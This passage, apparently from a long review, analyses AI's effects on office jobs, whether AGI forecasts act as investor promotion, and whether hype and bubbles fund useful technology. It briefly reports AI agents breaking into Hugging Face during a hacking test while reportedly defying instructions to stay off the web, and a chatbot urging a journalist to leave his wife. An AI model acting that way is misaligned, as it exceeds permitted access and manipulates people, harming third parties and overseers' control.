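Supporters of the replacement view reply that agents will learn to do these things too. Narayanan doubts this because AI is much better at tasks whose answers are easy to verify, and judgement and creativity are hard to verify. In July he said that language models seemed nowhere close to the great feats of human scientific creativity. Four months later, mathematicians and AI together proved the Riemann hypothesis. The proof fits his distinction, since mathematics is among the easiest kinds of work to check, but it is hard to reconcile with his July statement.

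Another of Narayanan and Kapoor's predictions has fared worse. They expected that AI wouldn't meaningfully outperform trained people at persuading others to act against their own interests. "AI systems out-persuade expert humans" (Hackenburg et al., June 2026) found that AI out-persuaded debate champions and was nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real donations. Giving to charity isn't quite acting against one's own interests, but it does cost money. The result also shows AI doing well at a task that no proof checker can grade. AI still does some tasks badly, but fewer than before, and Narayanan and Kapoor have been too confident about which ones would remain.

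Errors also compound over a long piece of work. Suppose a tax return takes ten steps and the software gets each one right 95% of the time. It would get all ten right on about 60% of returns (0.95¹⁰). At 99% per step, about 90% of returns would be right. To get 99% of returns right, the software would need to be about 99.9% reliable at each step.

This calculation assumes that errors are independent and that nobody corrects them. If a second agent fixes four in five errors, the error rate per step drops from 5% to 1%, and the firm gets 90% of returns right instead of 60% without waiting for a better model. So although the calculation gives good reason to distrust a long chain of unchecked steps, it is only weak evidence that AI will remain unable to complete long chains reliably.

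Real agents' failures also depend on more than task length. If only length mattered, an agent that completes 12-hour tasks half the time would complete 70-minute tasks about 93% of the time. GPT-6 Astra completes them 80% of the time. Some of its failures must have another cause, possibly that it can't do certain short tasks at all.

Which tasks an AI agent fails at matters a great deal to an employer. If an agent with 70% accuracy always succeeds at the same 70% of tasks, a firm can assign it those and leave the rest to people. If it fails unpredictably 30% of the time at every task, Narayanan calls it "pretty useless" for deployment. None of the agent benchmarks his team examined distinguished between these two cases. His team also tested models released over about two years for consistency, robustness to small changes and ability to detect their own failures. Reliability rose by only 5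 or 10 percentage points over that period, while accuracy rose sharply.

The usual answer is METR's trend in the length of tasks AI can complete. CBMM's *Advice for a (young) investigator* points out that the trend has the same slope at an 80% success rate as at 50%. But 80% is an average over different tasks, so an employer can't use it to predict which ones will go wrong. Narayanan's figure is also ambiguous, since a rise from 50% to 55% hardly matters, while a rise from 90% to 95% halves the failures. Reliability is improving on both measures, and a tax firm could probably use agents for whole returns once it knew which returns not to give them.

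### Obstacles outside the model

A more capable model doesn't change who is legally responsible for a patient's care. Narayanan and Kapoor cite malpractice liability, professional codes and medical device regulation as reasons why doctors who use AI to transcribe their notes won't start letting it make their decisions. They also argue that people need to understand work to take responsibility for it. For example, a tax adviser who signs returns she doesn't understand is liable for the errors but can't catch them.

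An employer might settle for the signature, though. Insurers might agree to cover software once they have a few years of claims data, and legislatures can change who is liable. Accountability will therefore slow replacement only for as long as people insist on it. Narayanan wants them to insist. He thinks a future in which AI owns and runs companies would be dystopian even if the AI did what its makers intended, and he wants policy to prevent it. The 2025 guide calls the normal-technology view "as much a prescription as a prediction", so part of the forecast depends on governments adopting the recommended policies.

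Some customers want to deal with a person. A client may admit to owning an undeclared flat only when an adviser she has known for years asks. Better AI won't remove that preference, but a lower price may. If the adviser charges $800 and the software costs $20, many clients will accept the software. The preference also protects some jobs much better than others, such as the job of a nurse, whom patients meet, compared with that of the clerk who processes their bills, whom they never meet.

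Adopting AI also requires firms to reorganise. Agents could do part of this work, as supporters of the replacement view say. An agent could map a firm's procedures, draft new ones and move the client records in far less time than a consultant would take. But it couldn't make the partners agree on whose department to close or who should pay for the changes. Narayanan and Kapoor point to air traffic control, which still relies on mid-twentieth-century technology despite the enormous cost of not modernising it. They attribute such delays to coordination problems and institutions that resist reform.

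New firms can avoid most of that reorganisation. Two advisers who start a practice with a team of agents have no departments to close and no old database to convert. Much of the gain from electricity also came from new plants. A new firm still needs clients, insurance and a licence, and agents can run a business badly, as the AI-run shop in San Francisco showed. Entry should be quickest in work like software and advertising, which needs few permits, and slowest in medicine. Where entry is easy, the need to reorganise would delay replacement only until new firms had taken the old firms' customers.

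The effects could speed up after a slow start. The essay *AI is Not Normal Technology* grants that Narayanan and Kapoor are "probably closer to right than wrong" on whether the labour market will be unrecognisable in 2035. But the version on the forum LessWrong argues that a gradual start doesn't mean AI will keep behaving like past technologies. Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge in a footnote to the guide that their whole thesis might be wrong, and that this is more likely if AI learns to improve itself.

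### When cheaper work means more work

Even if AI reduces the labour in each tax return, the number of advisers may not fall. Suppose each return takes 25% less labour and competition lowers the price by 25% as well. The lower price attracts more clients, and how many more depends on the price elasticity of demand, *e*, which measures how strongly demand responds to price. Output becomes 0.75^(−*e*) times its old level. Each return needs 0.75 times as much labour, so employment becomes 0.75 × 0.75^(−*e*) = 0.75^(1−*e*) times its old level.

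| Elasticity (*e*) | Output | Employment |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 115% | 87% |
| 1 | 133% | 100% |
| 1.5 | 154% | 115% |

The size of the price cut matters as much as the elasticity. If firms keep most of the saving and lower prices by only 10%, employment falls to 88% of its original level even when *e* is 1.5.

American manufacturing in the 1920s illustrates how this can happen. In the figures that Devine reproduces, factory output rose 64% between 1919 and 1929 while total hours of work fell only 5%, even though each unit of output took 42% less labour. In the formula this corresponds to an elasticity of about 0.9, but that isn't a reliable estimate because incomes and the population grew too. Fiszbein and colleagues found that electrification raised both output and employment where firms had initially been small. Where firms had been large, productivity rose without adding jobs, perhaps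 because these firms faced less competition and kept more of the saving.

Narayanan expects demand to grow in many kinds of office work. AI makes it easier to file lawsuits, which makes more work for lawyers, and he sees no real limit on how much text people might want translated. But a household needs only one tax return a year. The first price cuts may bring in people who used to fill in the forms themselves, and after that few new customers are left. Larger savings in labour also require much larger increases in demand. If AI cuts the labour needed for each task by 25%, output has to rise by a third to keep everyone employed, and if it cuts it by 90%, output has to rise tenfold.

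The extra work also has to require people. If AI can prepare a lawsuit and defend against one, more lawsuits won't employ more lawyers. The forum essay *Is AI as Normal Technology a misnomer?* raises the same question as Shumer: what work would be left for people to move to? Narayanan answers that they would specify, control and evaluate what the machines do, much as a crane operator directs a machine that does the lifting. Rising demand can protect jobs only if each unit of output still needs some of that human work.

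## The case that predictions of AGI work as promotion

Investors have to decide now what an AI company is worth, without knowing whether AI will replace most office workers within five years or change their jobs slowly over forty. People who see predictions of AGI as promotion think the predictions give investors an answer to this question, and that the answer benefits those who make the predictions.

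### Stories in place of calculations

The sociologist Jens Beckert worked out much of the theory behind this view before the AI boom. *Imagined Futures* (Beckert 2011) disputes the standard assumption in economics that people have rational expectations, meaning that they use all the available information and that their forecasts are right on average because their errors are random. Beckert argues that much of the information about a truly new technology doesn't exist yet, so people act on what he calls fictional expectations, images of a future state of the world that they treat as if they were true.

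Beckert calls expectations about the economy "fictional" in the sense that they become credible the way a novel does, by being coherent and mixing invention with things people know to be real. He doesn't mean that they are false. Novelists aren't trying to deceive their readers, and some economic expectations come true. In *The power of expectations*, Beckert compares the stories that investors and analysts rely on with advertisements for deodorant and yogurt.

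Such a story can greatly change how much an investor thinks a laboratory is worth. Suppose she expects the first company to build AGI to be worth $20 trillion. If she gives one laboratory a 5% chance of getting there first, that chance is worth $1 trillion. If she gives it 1%, the chance is worth $200 billion. She has no past AGI races on which to base her estimate, and anyone who persuades her to raise it from 1% to 5% adds $800 billion to the value she puts on the laboratory.

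Elon Musk, who owns an AI company, told Larry Fink, the head of the investment firm BlackRock, that AI might be smarter than any human by the end of that year, or the next at the latest. Justin Hendrix plays the clip in Tech Policy Press' *How to study the phenomenon of tech hype* and argues that the trillions invested in AI both require and cause this kind of hype.

### Promises that nobody can check yet

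*Deep Hype in Artificial General Intelligence* (Belsunces Gonçalves, 2025) builds on Beckert's idea by distinguishing "deep hype" from ordinary hype, which surrounds a product and fades when the product disappoints. Deep hype is built on a promise that civilisation will be transformed at some undefined date. Because nobody can test that promise now, attention and investment can continue for much longer.

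He finds nine kinds of uncertainty that keep the promise of AGI vague. Four concern AGI itself: what it is, what people would use it for, when it will arrive and how it would make money. The other five concern its consequences for government, the economy, relations between states, human survival and ethics. Vagueness helps promoters because they can reinterpret the promise after a setback, whereas a narrowly defined product such as insulin is much harder to revive after a failure.

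His evidence consists mostly of statements by prominent people and the sums they raised. In April 2025 OpenAI secured a funding round of up to $40 billion, explicitly to pay for AGI research. It was at the time the largest ever for a private technology start-up. He also points out that Sam Altman warns about the dangers of AGI while another of his ventures, Worldcoin, offers an identity and payment system for a world full of AI. Altman would then be selling both AI and a remedy for problems it causes.

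The theory fits some promises better than others. Demis Hassabis has talked of colonising the galaxy, which nobody can check this decade. But Mustafa Suleyman's forecast about office tasks can be checked in 2027, and Dario Amodei's about entry-level jobs in January 2031. Belsunces Gonçalves describes AGI as an "ever-receding" horizon, yet one of his own examples is Shane Legg, whose date has hardly moved in fifteen years. In 2011 Legg gave a 50% chance of AGI by 2028, and in November 2026 he still put the chance of minimal AGI before 2028 at over 50%, though his definition may have become easier to meet.

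Belsunces Gonçalves also writes that shifting forecasts often reflect funding cycles, but doesn't compare the dates of the forecasts with those of the funding rounds. That comparison would be fairly easy to make and would be much better evidence than a collection of quotations.

### How ChatGPT's promoters and reporters described it

In *Ask Me Anything*, Bareis (2026) examines how excitement about chatbots began. He studied the websites of six chatbots, public statements by 17 prominent figures in technology, and 86 *New York Times* articles, all from November 2022 to August 2024. He looked for recurring metaphors and storylines and found four patterns.

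He calls one pattern "strategic ignorance". Companies presented chatbots as sources of knowledge, although the models worked by predicting likely words and often got facts wrong. ChatGPT's opening page included the invitation "Ask me anything". Another pattern, "the weird and eerie", appeared when reporters published unsettling conversations, which made chatbots seem more powerful than ordinary mistakes would. In one, Microsoft's Bing chatbot urged the journalist Kevin Roose to leave his wife.

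In "the battle", product launches were described as an arms race. The newspaper exaggerated this more than the companies did, and Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, told it that words like "race" sometimes concerned him. Bareis calls the last pattern "crossing the line of the normal", meaning talk of apocalypse or salvation. It peaked in 2023 with two open letters. One called for a six-month pause in training the most powerful models, though none of the companies paused, and the other compared the risk of extinction from AI to the risks of pandemics and nuclear war.

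Bareis describes the promoters' claims as "bullshit", the philosopher Harry Frankfurt's term for statements whose speakers don't care whether they are true, rather than as lies. He also holds journalists, politicians and the public partly responsible for the hype, since promoters can't create it without an audience.

His finding about the arms race is valuable because it shows that exaggeration can come from newspapers rather than AI companies. His claim about indifference to truth is much weaker, because published statements rarely reveal whether the speakers cared about the truth. His 17 figures also include Geoffrey Hinton and the academic Yoshua Bengio as well as chief executives with products to sell. The material ends in August 2024, so it can't show whether people exaggerate what the models of late 2026 can do.

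Bareis recommends ignoring promoters or challenging their right to speak, because he thinks that even arguing about whether their predictions are plausible adds to the hype. If everyone followed this advice, nobody would notice when a promoter was right.

### When a warning is also an advertisement

Lee Vinsel, who studies technology and society at Virginia Tech, coined the term "criti-hype" in 2021 for "criticism that both feeds and feeds on hype". Suppose a company claims that its software can do everything a tax adviser does, and a critic warns that it will put every adviser out of work. The critic sounds hostile but has accepted the company's claim without checking whether the software can prepare a tax return correctly. Vice's *Big Tech Wants You to Think AI Will Kill Us All*, a podcast episode with Vinsel, applies the idea to AI.

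The argument came up again in September 2026, when the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic. He wrote that AI companies were "gambling with our lives" and added, "This is not a marketing stunt." Evan Hubinger, who still works at Anthropic, put the chance that AI would cause human extinction within a decade at more than 10%.

In *AI might “kill us all.” That’s still a savvy sales pitch*, Serazio (2026) replies that a warning can be both sincere and good advertising. Serazio argues that companies seeking trillion-dollar valuations need people to believe their technology is extraordinarily powerful, and that an AI capable of ending civilisation "can surely handle some work emails on your behalf". Similarly, in *Inside the cult of Anthropic*, d’Ancona (2026) discusses Anthropic's warnings alongside its trillion-dollar share offering.

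In *The extinction pitch*, also published in *Jacobin*, Seymour (2026) adds that the danger serves as a reason to build the technology, on the argument that reckless people will develop it if careful people don't. He notes that such claims haven't hurt valuations, and that internal reports put Anthropic's at $965 billion.

Warnings of mass unemployment probably work better as advertising than warnings of extinction, because an employer can estimate how much money replacing workers would save. If the tax adviser costs her firm $100,000 a year, software that saves a fifth of her time is worth about $20,000 a year to the firm, while software that replaces her is worth up to $100,000. A forecast that AI will replace office workers, rather than save them a fifth of their time, therefore also gives investors reason to think the market could be five times as large.

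But the companies' paid advertising looks different. Serazio studied more than seventy AI commercials and found themes such as efficiency and empowering entrepreneurs. In the commercials he describes, AI organises a book club or helps with a eulogy. If frightening people sold subscriptions, at least some of the commercials would probably try it. Fear may still impress investors, who can hear about it elsewhere.

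Seymour also applies his argument to an incident in July 2026, when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a test of their hacking skills. He points out that OpenAI had relaxed the models' usual refusals and connected them to hacking software, so in his view nothing "went rogue", and he doubts that OpenAI minded the coverage. Leigh Phillips disagrees in Jacobin's *AI Hype Is Real. So Is AI Risk* (2026), reporting that the agents defied explicit instructions to stay off the web. Hugging Face was also the first to report the break-in, and OpenAI admitted its part only afterwards, which makes it less likely that OpenAI was seeking publicity.

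### Whether the predictions depend on the profits

A prediction can be useful to a company even if people keep making it for other reasons. Its usefulness explains why they keep making it only if the speakers gain from it, the prediction itself brings in money or favourable rules, and people would gradually stop making it if the gain disappeared.

Most of the prominent speakers clearly gain from these predictions. Huang sells AI chips, and Altman and Amodei run companies whose value depends on what investors expect. However, Coxon gave up his job, and Hinton left Google in 2023 to speak more freely about the dangers. Sceptics can also profit from their views. Emily Bender and Alex Hanna, who describe talk of existential risk as a scam, published the book *The AI Con*, though the sums involved are tiny by comparison.

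A motive to make a claim weakens the speaker's word as evidence, but it doesn't make the claim false. A tax adviser earns a fee if she persuades a client that his return needs professional help, and the return may still be too complicated for him. If Huang would announce AGI whether or not it had arrived, his announcement isn't evidence either way. Listeners then need evidence that doesn't depend on trusting him, such as an outside test or a proof that anyone can check by computer. A motive matters most for claims that outsiders can't check, such as how good an unreleased model is.

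It is harder to show that the predictions themselves attract investment. OpenAI raised its $40 billion for AGI research, but it also had ChatGPT, one of the fastest-growing applications in history, with 100 million users by February 2023. Investors might have paid a great deal for ChatGPT alone. A fair test would compare similar companies that did and didn't promise AGI, but Belsunces Gonçalves and Bareis don't attempt one.

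Warnings of extinction may even cost the companies money. In September 2026, Altman, Amodei and Musk all called for AI development to slow down. Lennard (2026), in *Tech CEOs’ Doomsaying Is a Distraction from Real, Existing Harms of AI*, notes that AI stocks fell at the time, although she considers the warnings convenient for the industry. Share prices fall for many reasons, so a few days of losses prove little, but they don't support the idea that such warnings attract investors.

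The evidence that companies use warnings about AI to get favourable rules is mixed. The Center for AI Safety, which published the 2023 statement on extinction, helped draft a California bill that would have made companies test their models and accept liability for catastrophic harm. Bareis reports that large technology companies lobbied against the bill and that the governor vetoed it in 2024. If the companies had welcomed the warnings as a way to get favourable regulation, they would have had little reason to fight this bill. However, they still got the attention that the warnings drew, and the bill did not become law.

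Two years later the political response was harsher. Soon after news of the Hugging Face break-in, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar announced a bill that would permanently ban superintelligent AI and pause advanced research until the US had strict safety rules. Critics have also used the warnings to argue against the companies, as in Current Affairs' *If You Think Your Product Could Wipe Out Humanity, It Shouldn’t Exist*.

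Lennard suspects that talk of extinction has a subtler benefit, which is to distract people from the harm AI already does. But she also describes opposition to data centres and to AI in classrooms growing across party lines when the warnings were loudest, so if the warnings are meant as a distraction, they aren't working very well.

The weakest part of the promotion view is its claim that the predictions would fade without the profits, because people held these beliefs before there was much money in them. Legg made his forecast in 2011, and the philosopher Nick Bostrom published *Superintelligence* in 2014. Seymour himself says that fear of AI was part of the reason for founding OpenAI in 2015. Academics such as Bengio share the worry, and many others signed the 2023 statement. People who leave the companies often keep their beliefs. In September 2026, three years after leaving Google, Hinton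 called Hubinger's estimate "not unreasonable".

This reply is more convincing about extinction than about jobs. The 2023 statement is a single sentence about risk, and someone could sign it without expecting AGI by 2028 or mass unemployment by 2031. In *We're all going to die, but not from AI*, Ball also objects to the assumption that a technology's makers must know best where it will lead. Hinton's expertise in neural networks doesn't equip him to predict whether an insurer will cover a tax return that no human has checked.

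The profits explain why these beliefs have spread so far much better than they explain why people hold them. An argument about superintelligence could already sell a book in 2014, but in 2026 one junior researcher's resignation post set off weeks of international news coverage, partly because the company he was leaving was worth nearly a trillion dollars.

### Lying, selection and good evidence

Critics often leave open whether the speakers believe what they say. According to *Jacobin*, Seymour wrote on X that AI risk was "100 percent bullshit" and a "PR game", but his essay accepts that Coxon and Hubinger speak in good faith. The warnings could be both sincere and a PR game if the companies profit from what their employees believe. But there would be different signs if the speakers were lying, if they were sincere because the industry selects for people who believe this, or if they were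 sincere because they had good evidence.

If executives were lying, their private decisions would contradict their public forecasts. They would sell shares ahead of promised breakthroughs, keep hiring juniors as usual, and write sceptical emails that came out in lawsuits. People who left would expose the lie. Coxon left and repeated the warning more loudly, and Anthropic's hiring has shifted away from juniors, as one would expect if its leaders believed Amodei's forecast. In Anthropic's survey, over half the staff expected AI to be able to do most of their own work by 2030. They may own shares and so have a reason to exaggerate, but that many people would find it hard to keep up a deception.

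Bareis suspects indifference to the truth, which would be harder to detect than lying. One sign would be a speaker giving different audiences different forecasts at about the same time. Belsunces Gonçalves quotes Altman saying that after AGI the world "mostly goes on in mostly the same way", and contrasts this with his promises to investors of enormous returns. A stock market prospectus would allow a better comparison, because investors can sue over misleading claims in it. If a founder predicts mass replacement in interviews but the company's prospectus describes it as a remote possibility, the interviews deserve less weight, even though lawyers tend to make a prospectus cautious.

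Selection may have shaped the answers of Anthropic's staff, and it requires no dishonesty. Recruits who already expect AGI to arrive soon spend their days with colleagues who agree. Ball thinks Silicon Valley's leaders have come to believe their own myth in a similar way. If selection explains the difference, new recruits should hold these views before they start, and people who turn down job offers should be more sceptical than those who accept. Staff forecasts should also repeatedly turn out too early, without the staff correcting for it.

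If the beliefs rest on good evidence, outsiders who see the same evidence should move towards the insiders' view, and about 70% of the events that insiders call 70% likely should happen. Selection and good evidence can also both explain the beliefs, since people may have joined early because they noticed a real trend before others did. The case that insiders are lying is weak, but Amodei would sound equally sincere whether selection or good evidence explained his belief, so readers can judge how far to trust such forecasts only by their accuracy.

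## The case that exaggerated expectations help new technology along

Supporters of the useful-hype view think a forecast can be badly wrong and still raise money for something useful. A new technology usually works poorly and earns nothing for years, so its developers have little to offer investors except promises. Brown and Michael argue in *A Sociology of Expectations* (2003) that expectations drive development in this early period, before anyone has shown that the technology has a practical use.

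### How a promise becomes a requirement

The theory comes from the sociology of expectations, which studies how beliefs about a technology's future affect its development. Harro van Lente's thesis, *Promising technology* (1993), argued the field's founding idea, that people turn promises into requirements. One of its cases is the worldwide race for high-definition television. By 2006 the field was large enough to fill a double issue of a journal, and Borup, Brown and colleagues wrote its editorial, *The sociology of expectations in science and technology* (2006).

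Suppose a start-up promises that within three years its software will prepare entire tax returns. The promise is more attractive if it addresses an urgent problem, such as a shortage of tax advisers, and more credible if the founders have built something before. Newspapers write about it, and rivals announce similar plans. Investors then offer funding, but they want to know what they are paying for. So the founders turn the vague promise into requirements that the engineers have to meet: the software must read scanned bank statements, handle foreign income and get 99% of returns right.

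The money also buys the team a protected space in which it can work for three years without making a profit. Its backers tolerate errors that would drive clients away from an ordinary tax firm. If the team gets the software to handle simple returns, the founders can point to that success and promise company accounts next, and the cycle starts again. The gap between promise and product may or may not shrink each time.

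People may have to meet a promise they never made. Once clients expect automatic tax returns after one firm promises them, a rival firm needs a plan for offering them, even if its partners think the idea is foolish. Joly and Le Renard (2021) describe how promises coordinate many people's expectations in this way and make a technology seem necessary.

AI laboratories' expectations about future demand are similarly shaping how much data-centre companies build. *What Investment Data Implies about the AI Transition* (Wachter and Wachter, 2026) estimates that Amazon will invest $285 billion in 2027. The estimate is based partly on commitments by OpenAI and Anthropic to use enough of Amazon's own AI chips to draw seven gigawatts of power.

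The cycle can continue even when a technology is failing. Pesch (2019), in *Democracy versus innovation*, notes that promoters can blame a failure on too little money, too much legislation or a society that wasn't ready, while nobody examines the promoters' own credibility. The failure then becomes a reason for more funding. So the theory explains well how promises attract resources, but it gives investors no way to tell a promise that is slowly coming true from one that isn't. The Expectations Network, a group of researchers in the field, itself says that early hype is often vastly out of proportion to what follows.

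### What the fibre-optic boom left behind

Economists have made a similar argument about whole economies. Carlota Perez's *Technological Revolutions and Financial Capital* (2002) divides the spread of each major technology since the industrial revolution into two periods. In the first, investors get carried away and pay for more infrastructure than anyone can yet use, and a crash follows. In the second, other businesses learn to use what the investors built.

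William Janeway, an economist and venture investor, calls such episodes "productive bubbles". His examples in *Pinpointing The AI Bubble’s Economic Fundamentals* (2025) are railways, electrification and the internet. In each case, speculators paid for a technology whose returns nobody could have calculated in advance. A bubble can be productive in this sense even if most investors lose their money.

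The internet boom of the late 1990s depended on an exaggerated estimate of traffic growth. As telecoms companies laid fibre-optic cable, many people in the industry repeated the claim that internet traffic was doubling every 100 days. Andrew Odlyzko, a mathematician then at AT&T, found that it was doubling about once a year. Over three years, traffic would grow about 2,000-fold at the claimed rate but only eightfold at the rate Odlyzko found.

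In July 2002 Michael Powell, who chaired the US telecoms regulator, told the Senate that the industry had lost about $2 trillion in market value and half a million jobs in the crash, and still owed nearly $1 trillion. The research firm TeleGeography estimated that less than 3% of the installed fibre was in use. Global Crossing, which had built a worldwide network of undersea cables, went bankrupt with debts of $12.4 billion, and a Singaporean company later bought 61.5% of it for $250 million. An owner who has paid that little for a network can sell capacity very cheaply.

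These figures overstate the waste. Much of the $2 trillion was paper gains that nobody had spent on cable. Most of the cost of laying fibre is digging the trench, so extra strands in the same trench are cheap. Demand also eventually caught up with capacity.

But on these figures, the exaggeration also seems to have helped less than its supporters suggest. If use had doubled every year from 3%, it would have taken about five years to reach full capacity. Companies with more realistic expectations could have laid much of the cable later and still met demand. The bubble mainly lowered prices, at the expense of shareholders and lenders.

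Janeway considers the economic damage from that crash modest, because speculators had mostly bought shares and borrowed relatively little. This was truer of the dot-com companies than of the telecoms industry, which had a trillion dollars of debt. Still, the US recession of 2001 was mild, and the crash didn't bring down the banks.

The boom years produced inventions as well as cable. In 1999 Microsoft, trying to beat Netscape, added a feature to its browser that let a web page fetch new data without reloading. According to Stratechery's *The Benefits of Bubbles*, this feature later allowed people to do real work in a browser. Microsoft was rich enough to pay for it without a bubble, but it might have felt less urgency without a competitor that the boom had helped finance.

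### Start-ups that got their money in a boom

Single cases like fibre are easy to pick with hindsight. *Investment cycles and startup innovation* (Nanda and Rhodes-Kropf, 2013) offers much better evidence. It followed 12,285 American start-ups that first received venture capital between 1985 and 2004, and compared those first funded in busy quarters, when investors were backing many new firms, with those first funded in quieter ones.

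| | Busy quarters | Quieter quarters |
|---|---|---|
| New start-ups backed per quarter | 213 | 95 |
| Share that failed | 32% | 18% |
| Share that went public | 10% | 13% |
| Average value on going public | $376 million | $200 million |
| Patents in the first three years* | 6.5 | 5.4 |
| Citations per patent* | 8.4 | 5.5 |

*Start-ups that went public.

Start-ups backed in busy quarters failed more often, but their successes were larger. Multiplying the share that went public by their average value gives about $38 million per start-up backed in a busy quarter and $26 million per start-up backed in a quieter one. The successful firms from busy quarters had raised more money before going public ($51 million against $32 million), so these values don't measure profit.

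Investors might put in more money when there are more good ideas. To separate the effect of the money from the effect of better ideas, Nanda and Rhodes-Kropf used money flowing into buyout funds, which buy established companies. Pension funds and university endowments often decide how much to put into private companies as a whole, so when buyout funds raise a lot, venture capital tends to get more too, for reasons that have little to do with the quality of new start-ups. This extra money also led to more failures and larger successes. The pattern persisted when they compared firms that went public in the same year, and when they left out start-ups first funded in 1998–2000.

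The same investors took bigger risks in busy periods, but apparently only the experienced ones profited from it. Less experienced investors had about as many failures but smaller successes.

This is good evidence that plentiful money leads to bolder experiments, but weaker evidence that hype does, because Nanda and Rhodes-Kropf measured how much investors were spending, not whether they expected too much. Hype can make money plentiful, but the extra money in their test came from pension funds' routine decisions, which didn't depend on exaggerated expectations.

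### When a belief makes itself true

A start-up with a very new idea usually needs several rounds of funding before it earns anything. An investor who likes the idea may still refuse to fund the first round if she fears that nobody will fund the second. *Financing Risk and Bubbles of Innovation* (Nanda and Rhodes-Kropf, 2011) argues that this fear leads investors to choose safer projects. In a later version of the argument, Nanda and Rhodes-Kropf propose that extremely novel technologies may need a hot market to get through their early years.

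A simple example shows how a change in belief can be enough. Suppose many firms could each invest $4 million in automatic tax returns, with banks converting their records, software companies building the programs and accountants reorganising their offices. Each investment is worth little unless the others invest too, so suppose each firm gets back $10 million multiplied by the share of other firms that invest. A firm then makes a profit only if more than 40% of the others invest.

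If every firm expects 30% of the others to invest, each expects to get back only $3 million on a $4 million investment, so they all stay out. Now suppose an enthusiast persuades them to expect 50%. Each firm then expects $5 million back, a profit of $1 million, so they all invest. The share is now 100%, and each firm gets back $10 million, a profit of $6 million. The technology hasn't changed, and the enthusiast may have had no evidence for the 50%, but the result is better than the forecast.

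This works only if the technology can deliver the return. The $10 million is what each firm gets if everyone invests, and it could be lower:

| Return if everyone invests | Share of others needed to break even | Result if everyone invests |
|---|---|---|
| $10 million | 40% | $6 million profit |
| $5 million | 80% | $1 million profit |
| $3 million | Impossible | $1 million loss |

In the last row, a firm that invests loses money even if all the others invest too, so no belief about the other firms can make the investment profitable. But if an enthusiast wrongly convinces the firms that the technology could return $10 million, they will all invest and all lose money. Predictions of AGI exaggerate both how many others will join, which can help everyone, and what the technology can do, which leads firms into a loss.

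Firms can also coordinate without exaggeration. They could sign contracts that take effect only if more than 40% of them sign, or a government could agree to cover their losses. Anyone who argues that hype is useful therefore has to explain why honest methods wouldn't have worked. The argument is most convincing when the firms that would have to cooperate are too numerous to sign a contract, or don't exist yet.

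*Speculative Growth and the AI “Bubble”* (Caballero, 2026) presents a more elaborate model in which over-optimism can leave an economy permanently richer. AI does work that people used to do, which moves income to the owners of capital. They save a larger share of their income as they get richer, and their savings eventually lower interest rates, so the economy can sustain a much larger stock of data centres and other capital. But the process pays only once enough capital is in place, so it starts only if investors overvalue AI for a while.

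The outcome depends on when investors give up their exaggerated expectations. If they do so after the capital stock has passed a threshold, prices fall but the economy keeps the capital, and wages end up higher. If they do so earlier, investment collapses and the economy returns to where it began. Caballero shows that this could happen, but he doesn't estimate how near the threshold is, so we can't use his model to judge whether the present boom has lasted long enough.

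### Spending and revenue in 2026

The AI build-out is already larger than the telecoms boom. Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Meta spent over $210 billion on capital investment in the third quarter of 2026, 84% more than a year earlier, and expected to spend $720–740 billion in the full year, according to *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026). With Oracle included, Wachter and Wachter put the year's total at 2.4% of US output, compared with about 1.5% at the telecoms peak. The 2.4% figure slightly overstates AI investment in the US, because the companies also build abroad and spend some of the money on other things, such as Amazon's warehouses.

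The two leading laboratories earn far less than that. Anthropic's third-quarter revenue was $16.96 billion (EconoTimes, *Anthropic Discloses $895.4 Billion in Commitments, $16.96 Billion Q3 Revenue*, 2026), or about $68 billion at an annual rate. OpenAI's annual rate was about $50 billion. *OpenAI annualized revenue $20 billion less than previously reported* (Mills, 2026) corrected earlier, much higher figures, so people had been exaggerating OpenAI's current revenue as well as its prospects.

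Together that makes about $118 billion a year. If everything the four big companies bought in 2026 lasted six years, they would need about $120 billion a year to recover the cost, before paying for electricity or staff. The comparison is rough, because the four companies have many other customers and the laboratories can't pass on all their revenue. But the $120 billion covers only one year's purchases, and Goswami (2026), in *The AI Investment Cycle*, is right that investment is running far ahead of revenue. He considers this a productive bubble. Lynn Wu, in an interview with Knowledge at Wharton, likewise describes the investment frenzy as a vital phase that builds infrastructure.

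According to a Federal Reserve (2026) note, general-purpose technologies, which many industries can use, typically attract heavy investment before they produce any measurable gain in productivity. That is true, but an expensive failure would also begin with heavy investment and no measurable gain.

### Whether the spending depends on belief in AGI

Some of the spending meets demand that already exists. Chittum's *Why Big Tech earnings are a crucial report card* (2026) reports that Google's cloud revenue more than doubled in a year and Microsoft's Azure grew 48%. Microsoft's finance chief said demand still exceeded supply. Most of Anthropic's revenue comes from customers who pay by usage, according to MarketWatch's *Behind Anthropic's 1,127% revenue surge* (2026). These customers are buying work from today's models, whatever they believe about AGI.

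Cloud revenue exaggerates this demand, however, because the laboratories are among the biggest cloud customers and pay partly with investors' money. Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* that Anthropic returned to an operating loss in that quarter. When a laboratory raises money on the promise of AGI and spends it on computing, its payment looks the same in Amazon's accounts as one from a tax firm that needs the software.

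Anthropic's plans also go far beyond its present sales. Its purchase and lease commitments, mostly over many years, came to $895.4 billion, or about thirteen years of revenue at the third-quarter rate. If its revenue tripled, the commitments would equal just over four years of revenue. Tripling is plausible, because the combined revenue rate of OpenAI and Anthropic rose from $30 billion to $105 billion in the first eight months of 2026, according to *An update on AI's most important number* (You and Bye, 2026).

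Revenue growth has since weakened. Anthropic's slowed in the third quarter, and OpenAI's annualized revenue was about $50 billion at the end of November, the same as two months earlier. EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s Annualized Revenue Holds at About $50 Billion Through November* (2026) reports that OpenAI's revenue for the quarter was running nearly 20% below its own projections. Paul Kedrosky, an investor who considers AI one of the largest investment bubbles in history, had suggested to Derek Thompson that revenue from coding agents might be a "sugar high" that fades once most software engineers have them. Two flat months at one company are too few to confirm this, but they are what one would expect if he were right.

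Wachter and Wachter infer investors' expectations from the amount being spent on AI. For the companies just to break even, the AI sector's productivity has to rise about 2.7-fold. That alone would add about 5 percentage points to US output by 2030, several times what Daron Acemoglu expected from AI over a decade. Their most extreme scenario, with repeated further jumps in productivity, adds 58 points.

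So present products don't justify the spending, but a large and fast improvement in what businesses get from AI would, even without AGI. That improvement could happen even if most office workers kept their jobs. The calculation can't show that it will happen, because it assumes that the companies are investing sensibly.

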